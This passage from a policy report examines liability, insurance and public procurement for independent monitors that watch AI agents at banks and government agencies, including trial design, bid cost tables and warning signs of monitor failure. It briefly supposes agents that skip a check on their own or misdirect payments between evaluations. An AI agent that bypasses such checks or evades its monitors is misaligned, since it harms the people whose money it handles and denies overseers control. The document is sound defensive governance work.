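AB 316 would therefore bar the vendor from defending itself against the strangers' claims by saying that the agent decided on its own to skip a check. The vendor could still argue that it could not have foreseen the forgeries, or that the bank was more to blame for ignoring the alerts. The law creates no new duty of care, so a bank that owed strangers none before it took effect still owes them none.

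Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by some US senators to hold makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when somebody misuses the models.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Each member state must write these rules into its own law. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, and five countries,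 including Spain, had made no known public progress.

The directive has a rule that seems to fit monitors. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to do so when deciding whether the product is defective. The directive's example is a smoke alarm. A monitor's supplier could not protect itself simply by publishing the monitor's miss rate, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. But a miss would not by itself prove a defect, since the court must consider all the circumstances.

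A vendor can also be liable for a monitor it did not build. If the vendor sells the monitor as part of its agent, or agrees to the monitor's integration, a victim can sue both the vendor and the monitor's supplier. Merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as agreement, so a vendor that only provides the hooks a law requires is probably not liable for a monitor the state attaches. This gives vendors one less reason to resist giving access.

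The vendor whose update cut off the monitor would be in a weaker position. Manufacturers can often escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if their own software update caused it. Their liability isn't reduced if criminals also contributed to the damage. They can't use a contract to limit what they owe the victim, although a manufacturer may agree not to reclaim the compensation from a small software company that supplied a component.

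All this would do little for the 90 strangers, because the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as debts in a stranger's name. A stranger might recover the cost of treatment and lost earnings if a doctor certified psychological harm after months of dealing with debt collectors. A family would have a clear claim if an agent deleted the only copies of its photographs, but a company would have no claim for a wiped database. The directive also does not cover discrimination, so applicants whom the bank's agent unfairly refuses would need another law.

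The same gap affects the customers whom banks have warned about losses from their own agents, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with financial losses by making negligence claims over AI easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act does not entitle victims to compensation.

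### Building to the state's specification

If the state sets the monitor's threshold, the supplier may blame the state for what the monitor missed. US law allows a version of this defence. In 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a federal contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if

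- the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment met them, and
- the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Courts have disagreed about how far the government contractor defence extends beyond military equipment. It would be hard to apply to a monitor if the tender stated only results, such as catching 95% of forgeries, because the supplier would then have chosen the design. This is another reason to specify results. The defence's duty to warn is worth including in any contract, since a supplier that knows its monitor misses a certain kind of forgery ought to tell the buyer. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a similar but narrower exemption for defects that result from complying with legal requirements. A supplier might use it if a law set the monitor's alert threshold too high.

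The state itself is hard to sue. The US government has agreed by statute to pay for some of its employees' negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected claims over a fire in a Boeing 707 whose design the aviation regulator had certified. The regulator had decided to check only part of manufacturers' work, and the Court held that this decision counted as a policy judgement. Four years later it allowed a claim to proceed from the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the rules required, and officials have no discretion to ignore a rule.

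A regulator that assigns a weak supplier to the bank would therefore probably not be liable, but a government laboratory might be if it certified a monitor without running a compulsory test. Clear, compulsory procedures make the state easier to sue, so officials may prefer vague ones.

### What TÜV Rheinland owed the patients

The best-known litigation over a private certifier concerns PIP's fraudulent breast implants. PIP collapsed, so patients sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000 in German courts. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

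The EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case in February 2017. It held that certifiers had no general duty under the medical device rules then in force to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But a certifier had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when a careless certifier must compensate them.

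Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2020, ruling on a health insurer's claim, the same court held that a certifier can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed this in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the inspectors found the silicone, an appeals court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent.

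The courts reached such different results partly because the rules did not specify what TÜV had to check. A law on AI monitors should therefore list the certifier's duties, such as planting test cases every month and retesting whenever the model changes, and state whether the public can sue over a breach. US law is less favourable to outsiders. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled that a lender that had relied on an accounting firm's audit could not sue the firm for mere negligence, because the court feared unlimited claims. The 90 strangers have an even weaker connection to the certifier, since they had never heard of the monitor's certificate.

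### When the monitor stops an honest customer

A monitor can also cause losses by wrongly stopping an agent's action. If it holds a builder's $30,000 payment for two days and she loses a $200,000 contract as a result, she would probably recover very little. In a 1982 case, a company lost a ship charter and $2.1 million in expected profits because a bank failed to complete a $27,000 transfer. A US appeals court refused to make the bank pay those profits, because the company could have avoided the loss more easily and the bank had no way of knowing what was at stake. The law on business transfers now generally allows damages for lost profits like these only if the bank has agreed to them in writing.

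Consumers have stronger rights when a bank fails to make an electronic payment, although account terms often allow holds for suspected fraud. Someone still applying for an account has no contract to enforce. A US statute protects banks from liability for reporting suspicious activity to the government, but not for placing a hold.

If misses became expensive while wrong holds stayed nearly free, banks and suppliers would set their monitors to hold too many actions. A fixed payment for wrong holds would help correct this imbalance without a lawsuit. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the bank wrongly holds about ten actions a day. If it had to pay $50 for each wrong hold that lasted more than a day, it would owe about $500 a day at most, and nothing if its staff cleared the holds promptly. The supplier should pay instead if a fault in the monitor pushed the false alarm rate above the limit in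 its contract. A customer with an unusual amount at stake could tell the bank in advance and pay extra for a review within the hour.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a stated condition. California considered a very generous one in the March 2025 version of SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would have protected developers, deployers and users from claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct, if a designated private body had certified the AI system. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, which Freedman heads, hoped to become one of those bodies.

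The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious faults and sends the cars out anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace this immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which the victim could rebut with evidence. The enacted text gives even less protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text that CalMatters reproduces.

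The US SAFETY Act of 2002 still gives companies much stronger protection. Congress passed it after the September 2001 attacks to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products without fear of ruinous lawsuits. It offers two levels of approval, and the protections of both apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism.

| Safe harbour | Who gives the approval | Effect on a lawsuit |
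|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A designated private body | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, April 2025 amendments | A designated private body | The court presumes due care by the developer until it sees contrary evidence |
| SB 813, enacted | An auditor working to an identified standard | The audit is one piece of evidence |
| SAFETY Act designation | Department of Homeland Security | Caps the seller's liability at the insurance that the department requires, and rules out punitive damages |
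| SAFETY Act certification | Department of Homeland Security | Adds a presumption that the contractor defence applies, which only fraud or wilful misconduct in the application can defeat |

The department has approved software that resembles an AI monitor. In 2015 it certified cyberattack detection products from the security company FireEye. But the Act's protection remains largely untested. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the venue's owner, MGM Resorts, asked federal courts to rule that the Act shielded it because its security contractor held a certification. MGM agreed in 2019 to pay the victims up to $800 million, so no court settled the question.

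The case for protection is strongest for the monitor's supplier. If three suppliers equally split the $40 million a year it costs to monitor the fifty banks, each earns about $13.3 million. A single $500 million disaster would cost a supplier more than 37 years of revenue, so a cautious company might not bid. Protection could also persuade vendors to accept outside scrutiny that the law does not require. This may work less well than supporters hope, since the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 813 even when it offered developers near-total immunity. They objected to its vague criteria and to the industry's small role in the certifying bodies.

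The main argument against protection is that companies may rely on the certificate instead of taking care. The committee warned that developers would do the minimum needed to stay certified, and that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, added that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care. The enacted text largely adopts the group's position.

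The enacted approach seems right for vendors and banks, which control the agent and profit from it. For suppliers, a liability cap like the SAFETY Act's is more sensible than immunity, because victims can still collect from the required insurance. A supplier should lose the cap if it hid a known weakness or let its certificate lapse. If a $50 million policy had a 1% chance of paying out in full each year, the premium would have to be at least $500,000, or just under 4% of the supplier's revenue. The levy could cover this premium.

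Victims who still recover nothing could turn to a compensation fund. The EU's directive expressly allows such funds, preferably financed without public money. If the monitor detects 90% of harmful actions, it misses about one a day across the fifty banks. If each miss cost victims $2,000, losses would total $730,000 a year. Adding one cent to the levy on each application would raise about $912,500 a year. The fund could then cover ordinary misses, but a major disaster would empty it.

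### Logs as evidence and the incentive not to look

The log would usually show what happened that weekend. It might contain 90 suspicion scores just below the threshold, a series of alerts that no one acted on until Monday, or no entries from the monitor after Friday's update. US courts can admit machine-generated records with a written certification from a qualified person, so an engineer may not have to testify about how the log works.

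Good records can therefore cause a company to lose a lawsuit, which gives it a reason not to keep or study them. The committee noticed a particularly bad form of this problem in an early version of SB 813. Because the bill would have left only intentional misconduct punishable, a deployer would have been safer not knowing what was wrong with its agent.

Companies have responded to the same pressure after data breaches. When hackers broke into the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers asked the security firm Mandiant to investigate. The bank argued that the lawyers' request made Mandiant's report confidential, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods later interviewed people who handle breaches and found that lawyers sometimes tell investigators not to write a report at all, which leaves companies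 with less to learn from. The law firm Reed Smith warns that many European countries do not treat communications with a company's in-house lawyers as privileged.

The EU's directive makes a company more likely to be held liable if it lacks or withholds evidence about its product. A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product lacks logging that the law requires. If the case is too technical for the victim to prove a defect, she only has to show that one is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

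These rules would also be useful for financial losses. A state could presume that a bank was careless if the bank had lost the trace of a disputed account, or had kept the trace but left an alert unread. The state should also ensure that fixing a problem does not count against anyone. US federal courts already bar victims from using a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence. A similar rule for searches of old logs would let a supplier that discovers a new kind of forgery look for forgeries it had missed without handing over proof of its own fault. Victims should still get the underlying traces, since those existed before the search.

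### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been trying to exclude AI from some ordinary policies while selling separate cover for it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies by adding clauses from Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. The bank's usual policy may therefore no longer cover harm done by its agent.

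Specialist insurance for AI is growing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies that pay when an AI system performs much worse than it did at the start. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back these policies. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Insurers like these could require a monitor without waiting for a law, and they have a good reason to check whether the monitor works.

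Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the risk, although planted test cases and records of misses would help. They also fear that one faulty model or monitor could cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day. House fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, so everyone's premiums can cover the few who have losses. That does not work if all fifty banks use the same monitor and it fails everywhere at once. An insurer might therefore charge less if the banks used several suppliers whose monitors didn't miss the same forgeries.

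A liability insurance policy pays only what the bank legally owes. If a court finds that the bank owed the 90 strangers no duty of care, the insurer pays them nothing and has no reason to lower the bank's premium for a monitor that mainly protects strangers.

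## Writing the tender and judging the result

Insurers and courts might give a bank little reason to buy a monitor that mainly protects strangers. A state that wants such monitors will probably have to be their first customer, and it can begin by using them on the agents in its own offices.

### What governments have bought so far

Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) is the closest thing to a government-wide monitoring programme. It supplies US civilian agencies with tools that look for unknown devices, unsafe settings and misused accounts on their networks. In August 2013 GSA signed CDM agreements with 17 companies, worth up to $6 billion over five years. Each agency has a dashboard showing its own results, and summaries go to a central dashboard.

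In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program had not given any of the three agencies it examined an accurate count of the agency's hardware, partly because contractors had not always recorded a unique identifier for each device. A monitor of AI agents would similarly miscount them if one agent appeared in the logs under three names.

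The European Commission has bought technical help with assessing AI models. Its AI Office offered €9,080,000 in six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money came from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due on 25 August 2025 (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025). SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it belonged to the group that won the first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on risks to society (*AI safety project work*, 2026). These contractors model risks and test general-purpose models, but they do not monitor deployed agents.

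Britain has mostly funded research and development. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research, including work on how to control AI systems that nobody can fully trust. In September 2025 the government announced an £11 million fund for new methods of AI assurance, its term for checking that AI systems do what their makers claim.

None of these programmes buys a live monitor for agents, but a state that wants one can buy it centrally, like CDM, and divide the tender into lots, like the EU.

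### What US agencies must already do

Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), both dated 3 April 2025, set the rules for how federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22).

The memo on using AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), reserves its main safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI that decides benefit claims or detects benefit fraud is presumed to be high-impact. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, provide human oversight and let people appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these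 measures, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

The memo asks for testing and "periodic human review", where feasible, which is weaker than the continuous monitoring Rao and colleagues describe. Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the Biden administration's version required continuous monitoring, while this one leaves the frequency and depth to each agency. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical work.

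An agency can also decide that its system is not high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact as long as an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objecting that a tool can strongly influence a decision without formally making it.

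His objection is stronger when the reviewers are overworked. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would give agents minimal privileges, let them work alone only on well-protected networks, and monitor those networks continuously. If other agencies are as short-staffed, a monitor that needs many reviewers will not work there, however accurate it is.

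OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to renewals since then. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every three or six months. When the agency runs its own tests, it must use data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles real use. Contracts must also protect the agency from becoming dependent on one vendor, and must forbid training commercial AI on the agency's non-public data without its consent. These are good terms for periodic testing, but quarterly evaluations would not promptly catch an agent that starts misdirecting payments between them.

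A monitor is usually an AI system too, so M-25-22 would govern its purchase. A monitor that stopped benefit payments on suspicion of fraud might also count as high-impact AI under M-25-21. The agency would then have to give claimants a way to appeal the monitor's decisions, which would be a good idea even if it were not required.

Both memoranda appear to be still in force. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 includes them and shows no replacement, and the hiring advice in August relied on M-25-21. A later memo, M-26-04, adds a duty to obtain documents such as test scores and user guides from AI vendors, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. But Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" on 29 September,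 so a buyer should check for newer guidance before citing either memorandum in a tender.

### Listing the agents and the rules

Suppose a government has 200 agents that process benefit claims and pay suppliers. It first needs to find and list them all. This could be difficult, since attendees at one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained of not knowing who was using which systems, including on personal devices. M-25-22 excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use on its own initiative, but the list should include contractors' agents if they can access the government's money or data.

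The government should then obtain access for the monitor before it signs or renews the agent's own contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Galdón-Clavell found, for example, that Barcelona's hiring service had bought a search platform whose vendor did not disclose how it matched candidates or whether anyone had tested it for fairness.

The next step is to decide which rules a live monitor should enforce. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) suggests asking four questions about each rule. Can the monitor see the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for software to apply? Can the monitor intervene early enough without ruining the task? Could someone later prove from the records what happened?

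A rule that no agent may change a supplier's bank details without a second approval passes all four parts of Koch and Wellbrock's test. A rule against treating one district's claimants unfairly fails the second and third, because unfairness is hard to define and nobody can see it in a single claim, so it should be checked in an audit of many claims. The test is a sorting aid that they have not tried on real tenders, but it should keep vague aims out of the blocking rules.

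A central buyer should run the tender, and a body outside the agencies using the agents should make the final choice, so that no agency picks its own monitor. Central buying also helps small agencies. Langevin's example is the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., which was still developing its basic procedures for high-impact AI.

### A trial without blocking

The government should begin with a trial in which monitors can raise alerts but cannot stop the agents' actions. Three suppliers might read the same traces for six months, each for a fixed fee. Existing checks on the agents would stay in place, and staff would act on any alert that looks serious.

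The trial should measure the number of harmful actions, what they cost, how many false flags each monitor raises and how long a flag takes to review. For every harmful action, staff should also record whether an alert came early enough for a hold to prevent the damage. These records give a first estimate of r, the share of harm prevented, for the break-even test.

If the 200 agents together take 100,000 actions each working day and ten in a million are harmful, there will be about 125 harmful actions in six months. The government will learn of some only later, when a supplier complains or an auditor finds a duplicate payment, so it should count them again three months after the trial ends.

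Normal behaviour also changes. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. A monitor set to the 2017 gap would have treated a gap of 6.5 points in 2022 as normal. The government should recalculate what counts as normal at least once a year and whenever the model changes.

M-25-21's exemption for pilots could cover the monitors during the trial if the chief AI officer approves, but it would not cover agents already in full use. If the trial finds hardly any harm, the government should stop there and save the cost of the tender.

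### A competition on hidden cases

Suppliers that want the contract then take the same hidden test, run by someone outside the buyer's programme team. The test includes realistic harmless traces, some real incidents, and attacks invented by the testers. The European tender also calls for evaluation tools private to the Commission, according to the notice in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*.

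A common test matters because suppliers' published figures are hard to compare. Koch and Wellbrock cite the safety system ShieldAgent, which caught 90.1% of the violations in its own benchmark. In a different benchmark, leading models without special safeguards caught fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. The difference could come from the systems, the test cases or both. The models are also now old.

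Each bidder must price the exact configuration it enters in the test, including computing costs, and must use that configuration in service. Otherwise a bidder could win the test with an expensive model and run a cheaper one afterwards.

### Comparing two bids

This example uses invented figures. Two bidders remain. Bidder A charges $600,000 a year and Bidder B charges $1.4 million. The agents take 25 million actions a year, of which 250 are harmful, and each harmful action costs $12,000 if nobody stops it. Checking a benefit claim takes longer than checking a passport, so each flag is assumed to take 15 minutes at $60 an hour, or $15.

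| | No monitor | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0% | 70% | 92% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| False flags a year | 0 | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| Harmful actions missed | 250 | 75 | 20 |
| Price | $0 | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Human review of false flags | $0 | $750,000 | $187,500 |
| Missed harm | $3,000,000 | $900,000 | $240,000 |
| Total yearly cost | $3,000,000 | $2,250,000 | $1,827,500 |

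Bidder B charges more than twice as much as Bidder A, but its total cost to the public is $422,500 lower. Reviewing the correct flags would add less than $4,000 to either total. Yet Bidder A would win if the agency set a minimum detection rate of 70% and awarded the contract to the lowest-priced bidder that met it, a common method in federal purchasing.

With these prices and error rates, Bidder A is not the best choice at any level of harm. Its total would be lower than Bidder B's if there were fewer than about 90 harmful actions a year, but then neither monitor would be worth buying. Bidder B's monitor pays for itself only above about 144 harmful actions a year, and Bidder A's only above about 161.

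A shortage of reviewers makes the difference between the bids larger. Bidder A's monitor raises about 200 flags each working day, which take 50 hours to review, the work of nearly seven people. Suppose the government has only two reviewers, who can read 60 flags a day between them. They can review every flag from Bidder B's monitor but only 30% of those from Bidder A's. With Bidder A's monitor, the share of harmful actions that anyone acts on then falls from 70% to about 21%, and the total cost rises to about $3.2 million, more than the cost of having no monitor.

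The comparison assumes that every correct flag arrives in time and that reviewers recognise it as correct. It also leaves out the harm to claimants whose payments the monitor wrongly holds, which would count further against Bidder A. The buyer should redo the table with the lowest and highest plausible figures from the trial, and be suspicious of the result if small changes in those figures change the winner.

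### Two suppliers and an exit

The government should still hire both bidders if both passed the test. When the European Commission bought cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, it chose four providers to limit its reliance on any one of them, according to European Interest's *European providers win €180 million tender for sovereign cloud solutions*.

Having Bidder B watch 140 agents and Bidder A watch 60 would cost about $127,000 a year more than giving all 200 to Bidder B, if costs are proportional to the number of agents. That is a reasonable price for having a replacement already working in case Bidder B fails, raises its prices or loses its certificate. The contract could make Bidder A's share depend on halving its false alarm rate, which would reduce the extra cost to about $14,000 a year. Bidder A should watch agents whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

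Service levels should match the figures each supplier achieved in the competition and be checked monthly with planted test cases. They should also limit delay, require staff on duty at night and set the share of traces the monitor must read. Payment should fall when either the detection rate or the false alarm rate misses its target. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old one. Both the monitor's contract and the agent's should include this term.

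The state should own the traces, the flags and the reviewers' verdicts. The verdicts are probably the most valuable, because a new supplier would need thousands of flags marked right or wrong to tune its monitor. Some of this material may also be a federal record. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, this depends on facts such as whether the agency relied on the material in a decision, and an agency may destroy a record only under an approved schedule. A supplier can delete its working copies after a day only if the agency has kept the official ones.

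Serious alerts need their own route so that they don't stall as OpenAI's warning in May did. The contract could require the supplier to telephone a named duty officer within 15 minutes of a serious alert, such as one about an agent using a stolen password. The officer would have authority to suspend the agent. If nobody answered within another 15 minutes, the agent would pause at the next safe point. A copy of the alert would go to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, so that the office running the agent could not quietly close the case. An unannounced drill every three months would check that the number still works.

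The exit clause should let the government leave without penalty if the monitor loses its certificate or misses its targets for two months in a row. The old supplier would hand over the data in the common trace format and keep working until its replacement had run alongside it for a month. The government would be wise to practise by moving ten agents from one supplier to the other every year. If the move takes six months and a team of consultants, the government already depends on its supplier more than it realised.

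### Extending it to private companies

The government should publish the conditions for extending the programme before the first monitor starts work, when nobody yet knows whether the results will be flattering. After the trial, the monitors would begin holding actions on a few agents and then on the rest. A year later, reasonable conditions might be that

- the monitors caught at least 90% of the planted serious cases,
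- staff answered at least 95% of serious alerts within 15 minutes,
- at least 99.9% of runs had complete traces, and
- the total cost, including review and missed harm, was lower than with the vendors' own monitors.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, since vendors can read their models' internal signals cheaply. It also matters most, because it tests whether independence was worth paying for.

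Success with benefit claims would not prove that the same monitors work for banks, whose customers, attackers and agents all differ. The next step should be another trial without blocking, at a few volunteer banks. Volunteers are likely to be better run than average, so the government should expect worse results if it later requires monitors at every bank. That requirement would need a law and a levy or other source of funding.

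### Warning signs

Most failures of such a programme would be easy to miss, because a monitor that has stopped working produces few alerts, which look like good news. The programme therefore needs indicators for someone to check on fixed dates.

| What goes wrong | Sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore alerts | Alerts wait longer each month, or reviewers clear them in seconds | Cut false alarms or hire reviewers, and pause low-value checks meanwhile |
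| The monitor stops recognising harm after an agent update | Flags fall sharply within days of the new version | Run planted cases at once, and restore the old version if detection has fallen |
| Traces go missing | The payment system lists more payments than the traces do | Freeze the unmatched payments and find the gap |
| One supplier becomes irreplaceable | Its share of agents keeps rising, or a practice move fails | Move agents to the other supplier before renewing |
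| Nobody reads the reports | No decision in six months refers to one | Send fewer reports, each to a named official who must reply |

Flags can fall because the agents have improved or because the monitor is missing more. If Bidder B's monitor watched all 200 agents, it would raise about 250 flags in a five-day week. A drop to 150 after an agent update would be far too large to be chance, but the new version might make fewer odd-looking requests. Planted cases distinguish the two explanations, because an improvement in the agents would not make the monitor miss a forged invoice that it caught last month.

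Targets can also cause problems. Attendees at the workshops described by Rao and colleagues raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers reward reviewers for clearing flags quickly, the waiting time will fall whether or not anyone reads the flags. To detect this, a second reviewer could recheck a random 2% of cleared flags, or about one a day for Bidder B's monitor.

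A duty to report does not guarantee reports, either. New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias every year and to post the results. A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, cited by Galdón-Clavell, found that only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit. Nearly all the posted audits had passing results, as one would expect if employers with bad results did not post them.

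### Grounds for ending the programme

M-25-22 advises agencies to decide in advance when they would stop using an AI system. A monitoring programme needs the same kind of rule, because the office that runs it will always be able to justify continuing by pointing to something it caught. M-26-04 expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it. The programme could likewise end after three years unless an outside body, such as the national audit office, recommends renewal based on published results.

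The clearest reason to end the programme would be cost. If Bidder B monitors everything, the monitor and its reviewers cost about $1.59 million a year and prevent 92% of the harm, so the programme is worth its cost only if the agents would otherwise do more than about $1.73 million of harm a year. If the estimate of that harm is clearly below this threshold in two yearly reviews in a row, the programme should end or shrink to cover only the most dangerous agents. The estimate could fall for a good reason, such as tighter permissions that leave the agents little opportunity to do damage.

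The programme should also end if the vendors' own monitors or a few gateway rules do as well on the same hidden cases, since independent monitors would then add cost without catching anything more. It should end too if staff still leave a quarter of serious alerts unanswered a year after the government has tried to fix the problem. In that case the government should remove the agents' dangerous permissions, because nobody is available to supervise them. If claimants' files leak from a monitor, the government should suspend that supplier immediately, and a second leak would be a strong argument against collecting full traces at all.

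A year without a disaster is weak evidence for ending the monitoring. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, ten years will probably pass without one whether the monitor is useless or excellent. A single bad miss is weak evidence too, since a monitor that catches 92% of 250 harmful actions a year will still miss 20. Reviewers should give more weight to results on planted cases, response times and cost.

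The agents will still be running when the programme ends. The government should keep the traces and the simple gateway rules, which cost little, and withdraw the agents' permission to make large payments until something else checks those payments.
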